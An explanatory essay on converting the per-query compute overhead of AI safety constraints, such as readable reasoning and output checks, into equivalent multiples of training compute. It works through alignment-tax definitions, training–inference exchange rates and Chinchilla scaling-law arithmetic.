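# Converting inference-time costs of safety constraints into training-compute equivalents

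## Safety costs paid per query and safety costs paid in training

Safety constraints on a language model are restrictions on how a developer builds or runs the model, adopted to make it less likely to do harm. Most of them require extra computing power, either in training or each time the model is used. Removing dangerous material from the training data, or forcing the model into a form that researchers can inspect, changes what the developer gets out of training. Requiring readable reasoning, or having a second model check every answer, leaves the trained model unchanged but adds compute to each query. Researchers often report training overhead as a multiple, such as eight times the compute, and per-query overhead as a percentage, such as 30% more. These figures can't be compared directly, but converting the percentage into a multiple of training compute would put both on the same scale.

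### Training compute and inference compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes with parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Compute is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, use the two standard approximations:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, spent once;
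- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters for each token processed, spent every time someone uses the model.

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter as a token passes through the model (a forward pass). Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) therefore counts a training step as three forward passes, which gives the training figure of 6.

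In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The first rule puts the training compute at about 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The second puts a 1,000-token answer at about 5.1 × 10^11 FLOP, so the model could give about 11 million such answers before inference used as much compute as training. (These compute figures are calculated from the paper's parameter and token counts, not reported in it.) If a safety constraint required the model to write 1,000 tokens of readable reasoning before each answer, the compute per query would double and the training compute would stay the same.

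The rule of 2 operations per parameter is approximate because it leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) accounts for it by adding a term of 2 × layers × context length × model width. By that formula, the extra term equals the basic compute when the context is about twelve times the model's width, or roughly 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. A constraint that makes a model reason at great length therefore uses somewhat more compute than the number of extra tokens suggests. Mixture-of-experts models also need an adjustment because they use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, *LLMCarbon* (2023) uses the parameter count of the underlying dense model.

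Compute varies so widely that people in the field count it in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and a doubling is 0.30 OOM. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so two safety measures that each double the compute required add 0.60 OOM together.

Training compute already serves as a common unit for comparing improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare techniques applied after the main training run, such as giving a model a web browser or asking it to think step by step. Each technique helps on different benchmarks, and five points on one may mean more than five on another, so the paper converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with compute C, the gain from a technique is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute a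 model without the technique would need to reach the same score. A technique that raises a score as much as five times the training compute would has a gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Many of their figures are lower bounds that hold only for particular benchmarks. For step-by-step prompting, they give a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, at ten times the inference cost. For a method that generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and uses a trained verifier to pick one, they give a gain above 26, at 200 times the inference cost. They list the gain and the inference cost separately and do not compare them.

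### Leike's three taxes

The cost of safety is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this vocabulary took shape, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it act as its developers and users intend) compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none.

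Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which was online by 6 January 2023.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Mixing ordinary training text into the tuning recovered most of the loss.

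A *development tax* is the money and effort that go into alignment, including researchers, human labellers and compute. Leike's guess, which he called "pretty rough", was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, the delay was about nine months. Reusing existing code and data later cut it to about three.

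AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division, into performance, cost and date. Of Leike's three taxes, only the performance tax concerns what happens when someone queries the model, and it is the one he proposed a new way to measure.

The alignment tax is usually measured by subtracting scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the original model's score on a general evaluation minus the safety-trained model's score. This difference is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because an average score can hide large differences between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), one kind of preference training applied to one 4-billion-parameter model left its score on an information-extraction task within five points of the original, made it slightly worse at producing structured data, and made it much worse at a routing task.

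Leike suggested instead measuring how much extra inference compute would recover the lost performance. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs at a lower level Z′, the alignment tax is the percentage of extra inference compute per problem, T%, that the aligned model needs to reach Z.

His examples use best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2, it writes two answers where the baseline wrote one, and the tax is 100%. He then supposes that the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks and works this out as 4 × 10% = 40%. That is a slip. Four answers are three more than the one the baseline would have written anyway, so by the counting that made best-of-2 a tax of 100%, the extra is 3 × 10% = 30%. The average confirms it: nine tasks in ten cost 1 unit and the tenth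 costs 4, which makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 units per task. (Both examples assume tasks of equal cost and ignore the cost of choosing the best answer, which is not always small.)

The same quantity can be written as an overhead factor k, which is inference compute per query with the safety measure divided by inference compute without it, at equal task performance. A tax of T% is k = 1 + T/100, so best-of-2 gives k = 2 and the corrected example gives k = 1.3. If a checking step adds 20% to the compute per query and also makes the answers slightly worse, k is larger than 1.2, because the developer has to use more compute to recover the quality.

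There are losses that no amount of inference compute will make good. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest then scored around chance on two medical examinations. Asking such a model the same question a hundred times and taking the majority answer would yield a better-supported guess. On medicine, T has no finite value for it. (That was the intention, medicine being a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.)

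Leike converts only from lost performance to inference compute. If a constraint already consists of extra inference compute, his measure returns that same overhead. We still need to convert the overhead into its training-compute equivalent, which is the multiple of training compute worth as much as the overhead.

### Costs in units that do not match

Extra compute that a safety constraint requires during training needs little or no conversion. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights (the parameters that connect one part of the network to another) are zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand. The parts of the model responsible for a simple task are roughly sixteen times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality, and people can trace them by hand. However, these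 models require 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of comparable ability, in both training and inference. For designs that add compute at both stages, a training multiple alone understates the total.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim more cheaply. They force each layer's intermediate results through a sparse code and estimate that the model costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar performance. The range seems to come from two measurements. Their model of 1.3 billion parameters needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as an ordinary one to reach about the same loss (its error in predicting text), and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8.2 times as long overall. For their model of about 200 million parameters, the factors were 9.4 and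 1.47, which multiply to 13.8. Mack and colleagues give the whole range for the larger model, but the top of it looks like the smaller model's figure. The time factor is also measured in hours on the same hardware, not FLOP, so the result is a looser measure of training cost than the formula's.

Shilov and colleagues give the most careful conversion. Their method confines knowledge of a chosen subject, in this case biology, to a small set of parameters and deletes those after training. To measure the side effects, they trained four ordinary models of different sizes, fitted a curve of loss against training compute, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the treated model's loss. An ordinary model would need 5% less than the full training budget on general knowledge (6% elsewhere in the paper), 38% less on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which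 border on biology, and 99% less on biology itself. The same intervention therefore has at least three compute equivalents, and only the first two measure unwanted losses, since the purpose was to remove biology. Rathi and Radford use the same kind of curve to report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, where the loss was also intended.

The cost of safety work can also be negative. Leike notes that people on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain was above 3,900 for instruction following, with no gain on many other language benchmarks. A developer would have adopted this alignment work for commercial reasons alone.

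Set beside Leike's examples, the training costs look like this:

| Measure | Cost as quoted | In OOM (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model (Gao and colleagues) | 100–1,000× compute | 2–3 of training, 2–3 of inference |
| Sparse code in every layer (Mack and colleagues) | 8–14× training cost | 0.90–1.15 of training |
| Deleting biology, effect on general knowledge (Shilov and colleagues) | 5% of training compute | 0.02 of training |
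| Best-of-2 on every task (Leike) | 100% more inference | 0.30 of inference |
| Best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks (Leike, corrected) | 30% more inference | 0.11 of inference |

The last column doesn't support a direct comparison between inference and training compute, because an order of magnitude more of each may increase ability by different amounts. How much of one makes up for the other has to be measured.

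*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares several ways of changing a model's behaviour by their FLOPs, counting 2 per parameter for each extra token of reasoning and 6 per parameter for each token of further training. Further training on 10 million tokens therefore takes as many FLOPs as 30 million tokens of added reasoning. Someone paying for electricity needs this comparison, but it does not show how much more training an unconstrained model would have needed to be as good as one allowed to reason for longer. No published work appears to have converted a per-query safety cost into that amount of training.

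### What the comparison is for

A developer choosing between safety measures has a limited amount of compute and, usually, competitors. Leike argued that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Customers who reach a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily, and over time many would leave one that charged 10% more for the same work. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways, and he offers no pricing data for the 10% figure. (He would tolerate far higher taxes on AI systems that do alignment research and have no market to compete in.)

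If he is even roughly right about markets, developers are under heavy pressure to cut per-query costs, because those costs show up in the price. A training cost is easier to overlook, because the customer gets a model slightly weaker than it might have been and never sees the stronger one. A developer who looks only at price could then reject a monitor that adds 10% to the cost of each query and accept a training restriction that sets the model back much further.

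It is also a mistake to dismiss a 30% inference overhead because it looks small next to an architecture that costs eight times as much to train. A competitor without the overhead can use that compute for longer reasoning or more attempts at each problem, and sell better answers at the same price. The overhead should therefore be measured by the capability the same compute would have added elsewhere. That could be equivalent to a few per cent of a training run or a doubling of it, depending on how much training compute is needed to match the gain from a given amount of inference compute.

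## How an inference overhead becomes a training multiple

If a safety rule requires a model to write its reasoning so that a person can follow it, and the readable version takes twice as many tokens, the overhead factor k is 2. A developer that can't raise its prices then has two options. It can keep the compute per query the same, so that the model does half as much reasoning and gives worse answers. Or it can take a smaller model that costs half as much per token, train it for longer until it is as good as the old one, and use it to generate twice the tokens.

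Each response has its own equivalent in training compute. The *capability loss* is the factor by which a developer would have to cut an unconstrained model's training to make it equally weak. The *retraining cost* is the factor by which training compute has to grow to bring back the old quality at the old cost per query. For k = 2, the capability loss comes to between 1.4 and 2, and the retraining cost to roughly 2 to 4. (A developer can also leave the model alone and pay for the extra tokens, in which case the total depends on how many queries the model answers over its life.)

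The conversion has five steps:

1. Fix a task and a level of performance on it.
2. Measure k at that level, against the model without the constraint.
3. Choose an exchange rate between inference and training that fits the task.
4. Raise k to the power that follows from the exchange rate.
5. Report a range, with the task, the performance level and the date.

Most of this method comes from earlier work. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* contains the rule that k should compare systems of equal performance. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated exchange rates for several techniques. Their institute, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later built a formula on those estimates. Running that formula backwards for a safety constraint and using the reverse exchange rate to estimate the compute needed for retraining are original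 steps. The results for k = 2 are also original calculations, and no experiment has tested them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the cost of safety as the percentage of customer services lost compared with development at full speed. It models a developer that divides its compute between research, safety and customers, and one of its policies gives 40.1% to safety and 38.9% to customers. The percentage of services lost is useful to someone who owns all the chips, but it doesn't yield a training multiple.

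### Measuring k

Suppose a checking step adds 20% to the compute per query and lowers accuracy from 70% to 67% because it blocks some correct answers. If the developer then needs 50% more compute on every query to get back to 70%, k is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Someone who compared the two systems at unequal accuracy would report 1.2 and miss three quarters of the overhead. The same mistake can also overstate k. If readable reasoning improves the answers, the true k is smaller than an estimate based on token counts.

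The unconstrained model in the comparison should be the one the developer would otherwise have sold. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT to a raw base model of similar size, even if OpenAI used a lot of inference compute on the base model. If the raw base model were the baseline, nearly any safety measure would appear to require no extra compute.

The result also depends on the performance measure, as an experiment on a technique unrelated to safety shows. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested a model that runs tokens through some of its layers again, which adds compute to every token in both training and inference. A looped model with 0.8 billion parameters was trained on 5 billion further tokens, and an otherwise identical model without the loop needed 1.18 times as many to match it. The loop raises training compute by 16% to 25%, depending on the counting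 method, so it roughly broke even on training and left almost nothing to offset the extra inference compute.

After a short round of training on reasoning, though, the looped model scored 37.6% and its twin 31.6%. Part of that lead arose because the further training harmed the looped model less than it harmed the others. The original model, which had the reasoning training but not the further training, scored highest at 54.7%, so a developer who measured an overhead only against the twin would have picked the wrong baseline.

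A constraint's overhead may grow with the length of the reasoning, as it roughly does for readable reasoning, or stay the same size, as it does for a safety check with a set length. For such a check, k depends on whether the developer pays for extra tokens or keeps the total fixed. Suppose a query uses 1,000 tokens and the check uses another 300. If the developer pays for the extra tokens, k is 1.3. If the total has to stay at 1,000, the check leaves 700 for the answer and k is 1,000/700, or about 1.43. A check as long as the query would give k = 2 if the developer paid for the extra tokens, but would leave none for the answer under a fixed budget.

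### The capability loss at a fixed budget

The exchange rate s is the number of OOMs of extra inference compute that make up for one OOM less training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* expresses the same trade-off as an equation. If T is training compute, I is inference compute and f is what the developer gets from them, then for any factor x

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^s)

Dividing training compute by x and multiplying inference compute by x^s leaves the result, f, unchanged. (The original uses c instead of s.) In the original, f is the total output of all running copies of a model. For the conversion, f must be performance on one query, and I must be the compute spent on that query.

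A constraint with overhead k leaves only I/k of the budget for useful work, so the model performs at f(T, I/k). By the equation, that equals f(T/x, (I/k)·x^s) for any x. Choose x so that x^s = k, which means x = k^(1/s). The inference term then returns to the full budget I, and the result is

f(T, I/k) = f(T/k^(1/s), I)

The constrained model therefore performs as well as an unconstrained model that has the whole inference budget but k^(1/s) times less training compute, and this factor of k^(1/s) is the capability loss.

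*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses a formula of the same form. It multiplies training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is inference compute as a multiple of the usual amount and m corresponds to s. In its example, with m = 2, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and run with 100 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^31. Replacing ι with 1/k gives the capability loss, so a hundredfold overhead (k = 100) would make a 10^30 FLOP model perform like one trained with 10^29. *GATE* applies the formula only to extra inference, so this reversal assumes that the same exchange rate holds below the usual inference budget as above it.

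Doubling the compute per query is 0.301 OOM. For language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very narrow skills, Villalobos and Atkinson put s between 1 and 2. Dividing 0.301 by s gives the OOMs of training lost:

| s | OOM of training lost | Capability loss for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.41 |

The top row is the simplest reading of the evidence. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) takes Villalobos and Atkinson to mean that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses a rule of thumb that one order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute (the compute for the main training run). That makes s about 1.43 and the capability loss 2^0.7, or about 1.62.

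For a measured pair of figures, s is the logarithm of the inference factor divided by the logarithm of the training factor. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites a mathematics benchmark on which ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute. The base-10 logarithms are 1 and 0.699, so s is about 1.43 and the capability loss for k = 2 is 1.62, the same as under Forethought's rule. This calculation measures inference in samples, which assumes that a sample from a small model takes as much compute as one from a large model.

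The exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on how the extra inference is counted. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example of repeated sampling, saving 1 OOM of training takes 1.5 OOM of extra inference if the small model's queries are compared with those of a model trained on ten times the compute, and 3 OOM if they are compared with its own queries before the extra sampling. Part of the gap arises because a small model's queries use less compute to begin with. The right figure is 1.5 when total compute per query is held constant. Using 3 instead would reduce the capability loss for k = 2 from 1.59 to 1.26.

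The conversion should use logarithms, because dividing the percentage overhead by s overstates the training multiple when s = 2. The correct multiple is the square root of the inference multiple k, so an overhead of 100% (k = 2) corresponds to a training multiple of 1.41, while halving the percentage gives 1.5. The error is much larger at k = 10, where the square root is 3.16 and halving the 900% overhead gives 5.5. For a 30% overhead, the two methods nearly agree, giving 14% and 15% more training compute.

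Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* correctly calculates the tradeoff in orders of magnitude (OOM). In one case, where one OOM of training compute replaces two of inference, it raises training compute by 0.1 OOM (26%) and lowers inference compute by 0.2 OOM (37%). Doubling the 26% instead would wrongly give a 52% cut in inference.

### The cost of retraining

The other way to cope with the constraint is to use less compute per token. Let t be the number of OOMs of extra training compute needed to save one OOM of inference compute at equal performance. To offset an overhead of k, the developer needs a model that would use I/k compute per query without the constraint, so that the overhead brings it back to I. Training that model takes k^t times as much compute.

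Villalobos and Atkinson expect that on most tasks a developer can reduce inference compute by about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) by increasing training compute by 1 to 2 OOM. If a safety constraint doubles inference compute (k = 2), offsetting it through retraining multiplies training compute by 2 at t = 1, 2.83 at t = 1.5 and 4 at t = 2, where t is the OOM of training added per OOM of inference saved.

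These figures treat t as a constant, and for overtraining it isn't one. Halving the parameters would halve the training compute if nothing else changed. But the smaller model needs more tokens to reach the same loss, and the number rises steeply as the model shrinks. The blog Educating Silicon worked out how steeply from a corrected version of the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. It starts from the compute-optimal model, the one that reaches a given loss with the least training compute. A model half that size needs 2.5 times the tokens and 1.26 times the compute. At a quarter of the size it needs 4.62 times the compute, and at a fifth, 15.43 times. Dividing those figures gives the price of halving a model from different starting points:

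| Size before halving (1 = compute-optimal) | Size after | Retraining cost for k = 2 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 3.3 |

The range of 2 to 4 is therefore a rough average over a curve that starts almost flat and ends nearly vertical. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found an even flatter start, where halving the model size required only about 10% more training compute, but its models were image classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images.

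Developers who sell a model at scale have usually overtrained it already. Educating Silicon places Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, at about 27% of the size of a compute-optimal model with the same loss. Offsetting k = 2 through overtraining would mean halving that to under 14%, and by the formula even 15% takes almost 600,000 times the optimal compute. The formula is only a fit to data, but if it holds that far out, no realistic amount of overtraining would be enough for such a model. Its developer would need another method, such as pruning, which removes weights after training, or distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

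Such scaling laws also assume one pass through the model for each query. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that a developer choosing a model's size should count both the compute used to draw several samples per query and the improvement they bring. A smaller model can draw more samples with the same compute, so where repeated sampling works well, the table probably overstates the compute needed for retraining.

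### Why the capability loss and the retraining cost differ

If training and inference traded off at one constant rate, the two formulas would give the same result. Saving one OOM of training would require s OOM more inference, and saving one OOM of inference would require 1/s OOM more training, so t would equal 1/s. With s = 1.5 and k = 2, both formulas would give 1.59.

The estimates don't fit a straight line. According to Villalobos and Atkinson, saving one OOM of either kind of compute usually takes somewhat more than one OOM of the other. On a straight line, s and t can't both be greater than 1, but they can be if the curve of equal performance bends near the point where developers have settled, so that moving in either direction adds more OOMs of one kind of compute than it saves of the other.

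Educating Silicon's formula gives a 26% increase in training compute for halving the size of a compute-optimal model and a 15% increase for doubling it. The smaller model uses less compute for inference, but the larger one uses more for both training and inference, so a developer can't reverse overtraining to save training compute. Training less and inferring more requires a different technique, such as longer reasoning or repeated sampling, which has its own exchange rate. The capability loss depends on these techniques that add inference, while the compute needed for retraining depends on techniques that reduce it, such as overtraining.

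A comparison with a training constraint should use the figure that measures the same thing. Shilov and colleagues, and later Rathi and Radford, estimate how little training would leave an ordinary model as weak as the treated one, so their figures should be compared with the capability loss. Mack and colleagues' multiple of 8 to 14 measures how much more training their architecture needs to perform like an ordinary model, so it should be compared with the retraining cost. Comparing a capability loss of 1.6 with their 8 would make the inference constraint look better than it is.

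These multiples may change as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out a subject lowered the exponent of the scaling curve on that subject, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with compute. Similarly, if s changes with scale, a capability loss measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

### When the assumptions fail

Besides equal performance, the capability loss depends on whether the displaced compute could have improved the model's answers. Often it couldn't have. As Forethought points out, a developer can use 1,000 times the normal compute on a deep mathematics problem and no extra on a question the model can answer at once. If a check doubles the compute used on an easy question that needed no further reasoning, the developer pays for the extra compute, but the capability loss on that question is a factor of 1, meaning no loss.

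In an intermediate case, the constraint takes half the budget, but half of that share would have gone unused anyway. Useful compute then falls from 75% of the budget to 50%, a factor of 1.5 rather than 2. At s = 1.5, the capability loss is 1.31, compared with 1.59 if all the compute had been useful.

Repeated sampling can't go below one sample, as Villalobos and Atkinson note, so a model that already gives one short answer can't make room for a constraint by sampling less. Adding the constraint then requires a larger inference budget or a model that takes less compute to run, and a value of s measured on repeated sampling doesn't apply to that choice.

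Extra inference must also still be improving the answers at the point where the constraint removes it. Villalobos and Atkinson describe how the improvement can stop when a system generates many programs but may submit only a few. A filter has to choose among the programs, and because it sometimes chooses badly, generating more of them eventually brings no gain. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several candidate answers. In this model, more candidates are a better use of compute than more training data when the judge is good and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

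As the gains from extra inference shrink, s grows and k^(1/s) falls towards 1. For k = 2, the capability loss is a factor of 1.15 at s = 5 and 1.07 at s = 10. If the gains stop completely, the overhead costs money but doesn't reduce capability. The developer could even drop the samples that weren't helping and use the savings to run the constraint, without retraining.

Small overheads are the safest to convert because the exchange rate only has to hold over a narrow range. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own result on dividing compute between training and inference, which needs the rate to hold only near the choices developers make. A factor of 2 spans 0.30 orders of magnitude, and Villalobos and Atkinson expect most techniques to work over one or two. A factor of 100 would span the full two. *GATE* warns that beyond that range no amount of inference can replace a large enough training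 run, but a formula with a constant s will still produce plausible multiples there.

The plateaus move over time, so a converted figure needs a date. Forethought wrote that many techniques hit limits that no amount of inference could get past, but added that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times the compute of o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. If better training lets a model benefit from reasoning that used to be wasted, s falls and the capability loss from the same constraint rises. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. A check that doubles the compute per query could therefore get cheaper every year while the capability it displaces increases.

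## Measured exchange rates between training and inference compute

The range of 1 to 2 for s comes from a study that Villalobos and Atkinson published in July 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Much of the later writing on the subject reuses their figures. They had reasonable data for board games and for programs that write many candidate solutions, but no estimate for long written reasoning, which is what a rule about readable reasoning affects. Newer work fills that gap only roughly.

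### The 2023 estimates

For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a formula that predicts performance from training and inference compute, then traced the combinations that give equal performance. A developer can move along such a curve to trade one kind of compute for the other, but towards either end, each further saving in one kind requires a larger increase in the other. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore defined the span as the length of the stretch where a small further saving in one kind, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), requires less than six times as many OOMs of the other.

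| Technique | Data | Span in training (OOM) | Span in inference (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size against amount of data | Language models | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search | The board game Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | Image models | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Programming problems | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming problems | 3 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | – | no estimate | no estimate |

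These are the longest spans they found. Dividing one column by the other gives the average rate over a whole span, but a safety overhead usually covers only a small part of it, where the rate can be quite different.

The Hex figures build on an earlier experiment in Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and looks ahead by searching a tree of possible moves. Each position in the tree takes one run of the network, so a developer can change inference compute after training by changing the size of the tree. Jones saved copies of the agents throughout training and tested a selection of these copies on the largest board, with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold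 increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in inference compute. That makes s the base-10 logarithm of 15, or 1.18, and the capability loss for k = 2 about 1.8.

Jones had expected compute at play to be worth much less than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His later explanation was that a search at play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

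Villalobos and Atkinson extended the experiment and found that the rate depends on how well the agent already plays. Among weak agents, 1.6 OOM of extra search made up for 1 OOM less training. Among strong agents, replacing 1.1 OOM of search took 1.6 OOM of training, so s was about 0.7, because larger networks alone stopped improving short of perfect play and only more search closed the gap. At s = 0.7, the capability loss for k = 2 is about 2.7, which is more than the overhead. Since s can fall below 1, a constraint that takes search away from a system near the top of its task can reduce capability more than an equal cut in training.

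Pruning adds training compute to save inference compute. In the version analysed, a developer trains a network, deletes the smallest 20% of its weights, resets the others to their starting values and trains again, repeating this until the network is small enough. Each round takes less compute than the last because fewer weights remain. Getting down to a tenth of the original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute, so 0.65 orders of magnitude more training compute saves one order of magnitude of inference compute. The largest image models in the data kept their performance at that size.

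The exchange rate is less favorable for a safety overhead of 2. By the same formula, pruning a network to half its size takes 2.5 times the training compute, and pruning it further to a tenth multiplies that by only 1.8. The first halving takes more compute because the early rounds retrain a network that is still nearly full size. The result also may not apply to language models. Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that the largest image models had too many weights for the amount of data and were therefore unusually easy to prune.

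The repeated-sampling estimates use results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many programs for each competition problem. The two rows in the table correspond to two ways of scoring it. If the system may submit only ten programs, it needs a filter to choose them, and extra samples stop helping once the filter limits performance. Here 1.45 OOM of inference replaced 1 OOM of training. If the system may submit every program it writes and succeeds when any one of them works, much larger swaps are possible. On the fitted curves, 3 to 4 OOM of inference can replace 2 OOM of training at small scale, and 6 OOM can replace 4 OOM near perfect accuracy, so s is between 1.5 and 2.

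The 6 OOM span is the least certain number in the table. It comes from extending the curve over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson said they had low confidence in it. In results from Minerva, a Google model trained for mathematics, accuracy levelled off with more samples even when one correct sample was enough to count a problem as solved.

They gave no exchange rate for chain of thought, which means having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2023 developers either used it or didn't, so there was no range of settings to fit a curve to. The nearest data came from Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over alternative lines of reasoning. Its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps searched, much as the performance of tree search does in Hex.

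From all this they drew three expectations for trading less training for more inference, which in terms of s are:

- 1 to 2 for most language tasks, over about 1 OOM of training;
- 1 to 1.5 for tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, over about 2 OOM;
- 1.25 to 2 for tasks with solutions that are cheap to check, over 3 to 4 OOM.

The middle range is more a judgement about how techniques combine than a measurement. In Hex, changing both the network's size and the search gave a span close to the sum of the two separate spans, but most combinations of techniques were expected to fall further short of their sum.

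In his Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord equates one OOM of inference with 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training. This range is the reciprocal of the 1 to 2 range for s, and his rule of thumb of 0.7 falls near the middle. The two ranges aren't independent, because Ord cites Jones together with Villalobos and Atkinson as his sources. He also applies the rule well outside the range they measured for most tasks. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Only the extrapolated curve for programs that are easy to check extends that far.

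### The price of a smaller model

The first row of the table comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, and working through the formula shows how much a single average rate can hide. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below. The second term is the loss from too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little data. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

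Start from the compute-optimal model and call its avoidable loss, the sum of the last two terms, 100%. At the optimum the two terms stand in the ratio β to α, so the parameter term accounts for 45.2% and the data term for 54.8%. Now halve the parameters:

1. The parameter term grows by 2^0.34, or 1.27, to 57.2%.
2. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall to 42.8%, which is 0.78 of what it was.
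3. The data term falls only as D^0.28, so this takes (1/0.78)^(1/0.28), or about 2.4 times the tokens.
4. Half the parameters and 2.4 times the tokens make 1.21 times the training compute.

The first halving therefore adds about 21% to training compute. The middle column below shows the results of the same steps for smaller models, and the last column uses a corrected fit. All figures are calculated from the fitted exponents.

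| Size (1 = compute-optimal) | Training compute, published exponents | Training compute, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.21× | 1.26× |
| 1/4 | 2.9× | 4.5× |
| 1/5 | 5.3× | 14× |
| 1/8 | about 100× | impossible |
| Smallest possible size | 9.7% | 14.6% |

The bottom row gives the model size at which the parameter term alone equals all the avoidable loss. Below that size, a model can't reach the original loss even with unlimited data. By the published exponents, shrinking the model from half to a quarter of the original size multiplies training compute by 2.4, and shrinking it from a quarter to an eighth multiplies it by 35.

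The corrected exponents come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They read 240 data points off a graph in the original paper, repeated the fit and got α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The published values fitted the data badly, partly because rounding β to 0.28 distorted the predictions and partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their version implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for their Chinchilla model, while the original fit implies about 70. It should be the default. (Educating Silicon's slightly higher figures also come from a corrected fit, and the difference looks like rounding.)

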